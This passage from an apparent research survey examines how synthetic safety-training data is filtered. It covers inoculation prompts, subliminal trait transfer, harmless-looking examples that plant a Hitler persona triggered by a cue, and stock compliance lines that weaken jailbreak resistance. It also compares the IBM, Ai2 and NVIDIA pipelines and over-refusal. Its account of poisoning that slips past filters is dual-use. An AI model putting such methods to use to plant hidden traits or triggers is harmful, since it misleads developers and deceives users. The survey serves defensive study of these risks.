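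Synthetic data pipelines often do the reverse of inoculation by dropping the generator's instructions before training. If those instructions made the responses worse, the training data no longer includes what would have explained the bad behaviour. GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern. It learned to cheat from honest solutions, but cheated less when researchers kept the original system prompt in the training data.

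### How inoculated behaviour comes back

Inoculation can also tie bad behaviour to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer is harmless on its own, so a filter that judged examples one at a time would probably pass them all. When they asked the model its name, using the answer format from the 90 examples, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

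They repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. The rate was nearly 100% when the same instruction was present during the test. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back in some models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that uses an invented word as the cue. There too, negating the instruction or replacing the word with ordinary synonyms often still brought out bad behaviour.

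The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written its own training responses, and 22% when another model had written them. But training on its own responses did not clearly help Qwen3-32B.

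### Changing only the response

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) ran the opposite experiment, keeping the prompts fixed and rewriting the responses. They trained OLMo2-7B, an open model from Ai2, on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture. They chose which examples to rewrite using influence functions, which estimate how giving an example slightly more weight in training would change the model's behaviour. They picked the 1,600 examples (2.5%) estimated to strengthen refusals of harmful requests the most.

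They then retrained the model with those examples deleted, or with their responses replaced by either refusals or statements of compliance. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Change to the 1,600 examples | Harmful requests, HarmBench | Harmful jailbreaks, WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.784 | 0.472 |
| Responses replaced by refusals | 0.859 | 0.880 | 0.252 |
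| Responses replaced by compliance | 0.416 | 0.334 | 0.252 |

Deleting the examples hardly changed how the model handled harmful requests, but rewriting their responses to comply more than halved its score on the jailbreaks. The compliant responses were stock lines such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." These lines contain no dangerous information, so a response filter that checked only for that would pass them.

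The choice of examples also mattered, at least for refusals. Putting refusals into 1,600 random examples barely changed either harmful-request score, but putting compliance into random examples still did considerable damage.

Luo and colleagues interpret the drop in the XSTest score after adding refusals as a sign of over-refusal. But the score dropped just as far after adding compliance, so it probably also reflects how the model handled the test's unsafe prompts.

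This fits with the experiments on insecure code. What a model learns from an example can depend on both the request and the response, so a filter that checks only one of them will misjudge some examples.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Some data can pass on a trait that isn't visible in the request, the answer or the pair. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their procedure. A teacher model gets a system prompt such as "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any output that refers to the trait. They then train a student, which starts as the same model without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

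The student then names cats more often than before when asked about its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a smaller Qwen model.

They explain it by the teacher and student having started from the same parameters. A simplified case shows why this could matter. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the original model's by a small step Δ. On any input, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that starts from the original model and trains to match the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, takes a step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

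Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher or at least not away from it. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so nothing guarantees the same result.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different parameters, but later work has found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference, and counted the students that were more likely than every control to name the animal.

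| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four shares are well above what chance would produce. A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Transfer between different models may also be easier when the data is richer than lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

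Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter might therefore expose some hidden traits by comparing a generator's output statistics with those of a clean copy, though nobody reading the individual examples would notice those traits.

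A model that only scores text can pass on a trait too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained on its own outputs, and a judge with a hidden preference scored each one. The student picked up the preference through the scores alone. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. Output filters also select text by a model's scores, so a biased filter could conceivably add a trait that the generator never had.

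The problem may extend to more practical data. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found that models still learned misaligned behaviour from synthetic data for AI agents after the harmful actions were filtered out.

### Scoring data by its predicted effect

When a trait isn't visible in the text, a developer can try to predict how training on the text will change the model. One way is to use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The "persona" here is the assistant's own character, not a seed that describes a user.

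The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. It starts with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, from which an automated process extracts the model's internal activations with and without that trait. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages. To score a training pair with prompt x and response y, the developer compares y with y₀, the response that the untrained model would have given:

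d(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)]

where a is the average activation over a response. A high score predicts that training on the pair will push the model towards the trait.

The score depends on the whole pair, since changing the prompt also changes the model's own answer. Insecure code should score lower on a vector for malice when the user asks for it, because the model's own answer would probably contain insecure code too. This agrees with the results from the teaching dataset and inoculation.

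Generating a response to every prompt takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the activation at the end of the prompt in place of the one for the model's own response. It ranks ordinary-looking instruction data with a compliance vector. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples sharply raised the attack success rate, while the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples preserved the model's safety. In *Concept Influence* (2026), filtering by projection difference, which is the score d, reduced sycophancy more than influence functions did in a Qwen model trained on data that causes emergent misalignment.

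A guard model's probabilities may also be more informative than its labels. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), WildGuard labelled the bad training examples "unsafe", which doesn't show which of them matter most, but the probabilities behind those labels carried a lot of information about which were worse.

These methods seem to work best when the bad behaviour comes from a narrow, identifiable set of examples. The July 2026 post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests on broad behaviours learned from a varied fine-tuning dataset. The researchers removed examples chosen by classifiers trained on activations, by methods related to persona vectors, or by Gemini 3 Flash, which read every document. This often worked worse than removing examples at random. One possible reason is that many examples each contribute a little to a broad behaviour, so removing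 the highest-scoring ones leaves most of the cause in place.

Persona vectors also require a developer to name the trait in advance, which is difficult if the trait came from a generator by accident. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead examines the student after training. It identifies the trait without access to the training data by comparing the changes in the student's parameters with directions that correspond to words. This could alert a developer to a trait that the filters missed, but only after the student has learned it.

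## Which filters do published pipelines use, and at which stage?

Developers who publish their safety-data pipelines seldom describe removing harmful seeds. They usually start from harmful material on purpose and check the generated prompts, the responses or both. When building general chat data, a developer may delete the same kind of prompt that it needs for safety data.

### A pipeline that keeps only unsafe requests

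IBM's pipeline, which *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* introduced in August 2026, starts from a written policy. Each policy lists what a reply to one kind of risky request may and may not contain. One sample policy, for places where adults can drink legally, covers minors who want beer. Another, for places that ban alcohol, covers every request about drinking, including a tourist's question about bars. So whether a request counts as unsafe depends on where a company will use the assistant.

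The pipeline has five stages:

1. A generator reads the policy and a few example requests, which act as seeds, and writes new requests that would break the policy.
2. A word-overlap check removes requests that repeat the seeds or each other.
3. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, labels each request under the policy, and the pipeline keeps only the unsafe ones.
4. The generator writes a refusal to each remaining request, using the policy's list of permitted content.
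5. Granite Guardian labels the responses, and the pipeline keeps only the safe ones.

The process repeats with a new random draw of examples until it produces the number of pairs the developer requested. The IBM team trained small add-ons for models on these pairs and reports success, but gives no scores and does not report what share of pairs passed the filters.

The team noticed that open models struggled to write malicious requests for some risks. An earlier version of the pipeline, which had no policies, produced harmless requests instead, without any warning. The stricter filter revealed the shortage of malicious requests, which removing harmful seeds would have made worse. The team responded by showing the generator more examples.

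Some filtering happened before any seed existed. A group that included lawyers, security specialists and AI scientists reduced 102 draft policies to 80, mostly by merging duplicates. The person with final authority also rejected some because the risk didn't seem to need a policy. The pipeline never generates anything about a risk dropped at this stage.

### Why the two filters point in opposite directions

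Every request in the IBM pipeline ends up with a refusal, so a harmless request would do damage.

| Request | Response | What the pair teaches | Stage that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Refusal | To refuse harmful requests | None |
| Unsafe | Harmful answer | To comply with them | 5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | Over-refusal | 3 |

The check on responses can't catch the last kind of pair, because a refusal contains nothing unsafe. Only the check on requests can.

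That check is less reliable when the generator often fails to produce the unsafe requests it is asked for. Suppose the guard model catches 90% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 80% of the generated requests are unsafe, only 1.4% of the requests the guard model keeps are harmless. If only 10% are unsafe, a third of the requests it keeps are harmless, and the pipeline pairs them all with refusals.

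The IBM pipeline's response filter can be used unchanged on general data, but its request filter would delete ordinary prompts, such as algebra problems and recipes, and keep only the 1% or 2% that are harmful. Safety data also needs harmless requests worded like malicious ones, which the IBM team reports filtering out. When Li and colleagues replaced half the harmful requests with prompts of this kind, unnecessary refusals fell by half.

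### Rewriting the answers that fail

*GR-SAP* (March 2026) describes a pipeline whose only seeds are 38 short phrases, such as "theft" and "hate speech". For each phrase, the researchers tell a chat model that it once refused a request that raised concerns about that topic, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first words of its reply, so the model continues by inventing a request. They generate 512 requests per phrase, or 19,456 in total.

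Three filters then remove requests that are unusually predictable or unpredictable, nearly duplicate other requests, or stray from the phrase. None of them measures harmfulness, and they made little difference to safety. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks with the safety data mixed in, Llama 3 gave harmful answers an average of 5.9% of the time when the safety data was unfiltered and 6.0% when all three filters were applied.

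How the responses were handled mattered much more. WildGuard flagged the unsafe ones, usually less than 10% of the data. Deleting those examples lowered the rate of harmful answers to 5.0%. Keeping the examples but replacing the responses with refusals, which the model wrote after being told the requests were harmful, lowered it to 0.6%. OLMo 2, which was safer to begin with, barely changed.

Some of that gain may come from repetition. When flagged requests were plentiful enough, the researchers drew half of the safety examples from them, so the model saw these hard cases far more often than they occurred in the data. The rewriting step also depends on the guard model being right. One request that Llama 3 answered was for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, and a refusal there could teach the model to over-refuse. The experiments measured harmful answers and task accuracy, so they can't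 show whether over-refusal increased.

Relying on the labels that come with a dataset can make a model less safe. In one experiment, researchers removed every example labelled unsafe from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and mixed the rest into the training data. Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose to 31.6%, compared with 6.3% with no safety data.

### Keeping one example in 500

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) wanted a small dataset for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, so in *STAR-1* they discarded nearly everything they collected. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, and removing duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then answered each one with the policy for its category included in the prompt.

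GPT-4o gave each response three scores from 0 to 10, for safety, applying the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses, or 5.8%, scored 10 on all three. The pipeline then removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained. This step can partly correct the shift in topics that a strict response filter causes.

Training on those 1,000 examples raised the average share of safe answers from 54% to 94% across five models. On two of the models, Wang and colleagues also tested training on 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the same pipeline. Models trained on the high-scoring set gave 92% safe answers, compared with 80% for the lower-scoring set. This supports strict filtering, but the two sets contain different requests, so better responses may not explain the whole gap.

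The trained models also refused too many harmless requests. To fix this, the researchers used the 1,000 harmful requests as seeds for borderline prompts, as OR-Bench and FalseReject do. GPT-4o rewrote them as harmless requests with a similar structure, and 915 passed a check. With these added to the training data, two models answered 78% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 69%, but their share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94% to 90%.

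### Opposite rules within one dataset

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later family of models, gives removal rates for each dataset and filter. In the WildChat data, one filter used the dataset's tags to remove unsafe prompts and responses, and another removed or reduced irrelevant topics, such as requests for images and excessive greetings. Of 74,997 WildChat prompts that Tülu 3 had not used, 36,417 remained. A single stage removed 48%, but the report doesn't give the unsafe share of that.

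The safety data pairs prompts from Tülu 3 with new responses from DeepSeek-R1. The unsafe-tag filter did not apply to this data, and 99% of it passed the remaining checks for faults such as incomplete answers and mentions of other developers. The pipeline could therefore delete a request for help with a crime from one part of the dataset and keep it in another.

In the version for the 7-billion-parameter model, the safety sets contain 89,642 of about 2.27 million examples, or 4%. That fraction is slightly below the lowest non-zero safety fraction that Minder and colleagues tested, but it amounts to about six times as many safety examples as they used at that level. Removing unsafe chat prompts matters less when separate datasets supply this many safety examples.

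*Olmo 3* also describes 223,123 instruction-following examples written from NVIDIA's personas. The listed filters check these examples for formatting problems, repetition and similar faults, but none checks the personas for safety. For preference data, Ai2 filtered only the chosen responses, to preserve their contrast with the rejected ones.

### What the large developers disclose

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a safety set that NVIDIA built from four public collections of unsafe prompts and jailbreaks, balanced with safe prompts. NVIDIA added instructions to the unsafe prompts to get suitable refusals, such as a reply that points someone at risk of suicide to a helpline, and then filtered the responses with a classifier. *Nemotron 3 Super* adds a third option besides support and refusal, which is to answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest.

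*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses general chat prompts from WildChat and another collection of real conversations. NVIDIA also used personas to write instruction-following prompts, and checked whether the responses followed the instructions. The paper describes no safety filter on the personas and gives no rejection rate for the safety data.

Both NVIDIA and Ai2 filtered outputs for political content, which a safety policy might not cover. NVIDIA found that some generators included nationalistic phrases in their reasoning, and removed responses that matched patterns such as "our values". Ai2 removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. The generators introduced this content, so filtering the seed prompts would not have caught it.

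Other reports are less specific. In its section on safety training, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions "careful input data pre-processing" and the removal of personal information. It doesn't say whether Google filtered seeds, generated prompts or responses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate models for safety and capabilities, then combining them into one. The safety filters it explains removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus.

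OpenAI has described the judge that filters its safe-completions. However, Röttger and colleagues could not inspect Meta's safety data for Llama 2, and the full recipe for Qwen3.5-4B is unpublished. A company may filter its seed prompts without reporting it, so a report that doesn't mention seed filtering doesn't show that the company skipped it.

Missing details matter because a few examples can change what a model learns. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a shipping charter, then on 8,192 decisions consistent with both following the charter and pursuing profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut that to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. If developers report only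 that a classifier filtered the responses, readers can't tell whether bad examples still make up 2% of the data. Baines and colleagues also warn that their methods may not match what leading companies currently do, and call for more openness.

### The pipelines compared

| Data | Starting material | Prompt stage | Response stage | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite.Trust | A policy and example requests | Keep only unsafe | Keep only safe | Not reported |
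| GR-SAP | 38 phrases | Remove odd, repeated and off-topic requests | Rewrite unsafe responses | All responses that reach the guard model |
| STAR-1 | 529,816 harmful instructions | Remove duplicates | Keep only perfect scores, then balance topics | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3, new WildChat prompts | 74,997 real prompts | Remove unsafe and irrelevant | Remove unsafe and faulty | 49% |
| Olmo 3, safety sets | 90,674 prompts | Keep unsafe | Remove faulty | 99% |
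| Nemotron 3 Nano, safety set | Four collections of unsafe prompts, plus safe ones | Keep both kinds | Remove unsafe | Not reported |

None of the six pipelines has a documented safety filter on seeds. The closest is the removal of unsafe WildChat prompts, which are complete requests from real users rather than seeds. Wang and colleagues wanted 1,000 excellent examples and Ai2 wanted millions of adequate ones, so the survival rates can't be used to rank quality.

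The pipelines differ more in their record-keeping than in their filters. Ai2 publishes removal rates and links to its scripts, so an outsider could reconstruct much of what it removed. Wang and colleagues report a count after each step and the mix of topics before and after filtering. Losses are easiest to miss in the IBM pipeline, because it keeps generating until it reaches its target. To detect them, a developer would need to log how many requests each risk required, as well as how many pairs it produced.

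### Classifier calls per retained example

Suppose a seed filter passes a share k_s of seeds, each accepted seed yields g prompts, and the prompt and response filters pass shares k_p and k_r. With one classifier call per item, the number of calls for each example that survives is

C = (1/(g·k_s) + 1 + k_p) / (k_p·k_r)

The three terms in the numerator are the calls on seeds, prompts and responses. If a pipeline doesn't filter at one of these stages, that stage's term is 0 and its pass rate is 1. The first four rows below use invented pass rates, and the others use published counts.

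| Pipeline | Assumptions or counts | Calls per retained example |
|---|---|---|
| General data, seed filter only | 10 prompts per seed, 99% of seeds pass | 0.1 |
| General data, prompt and response filters | 99% pass each | 2.0 |
| Granite.Trust design, willing generator | 50% of requests unsafe, 95% of responses safe | 3.2 |
| Granite.Trust design, reluctant generator | 10% of requests unsafe, 95% of responses safe | 11.6 |
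| GR-SAP | One check per response, all kept | 1.0 |
| STAR-1 | Two GPT-4o calls for each of 40,961 instructions, 1,000 kept | 82 |
| RIP on WildChat | 64 reward scores for each of 20,000 prompts, 4,538 kept | 282 |

A seed filter uses by far the fewest calls, but adding one to a general pipeline that already checks prompts and responses raises the total from 2.0 calls to 2.1, because nearly everything passes the later checks anyway. The strictness of the filters affects the number of calls much more than the stage at which a developer applies them.

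The calls also differ in how much compute they need. A small guard model needs very little to label a one-line persona, while GPT-4o had to read a full reasoning trace for each STAR-1 response. Generating and checking all the GR-SAP data took about 13 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre chip, at roughly 25 requests per second. Writing the STAR-1 responses may well have taken more compute than judging them, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote 41 for every one the researchers kept.
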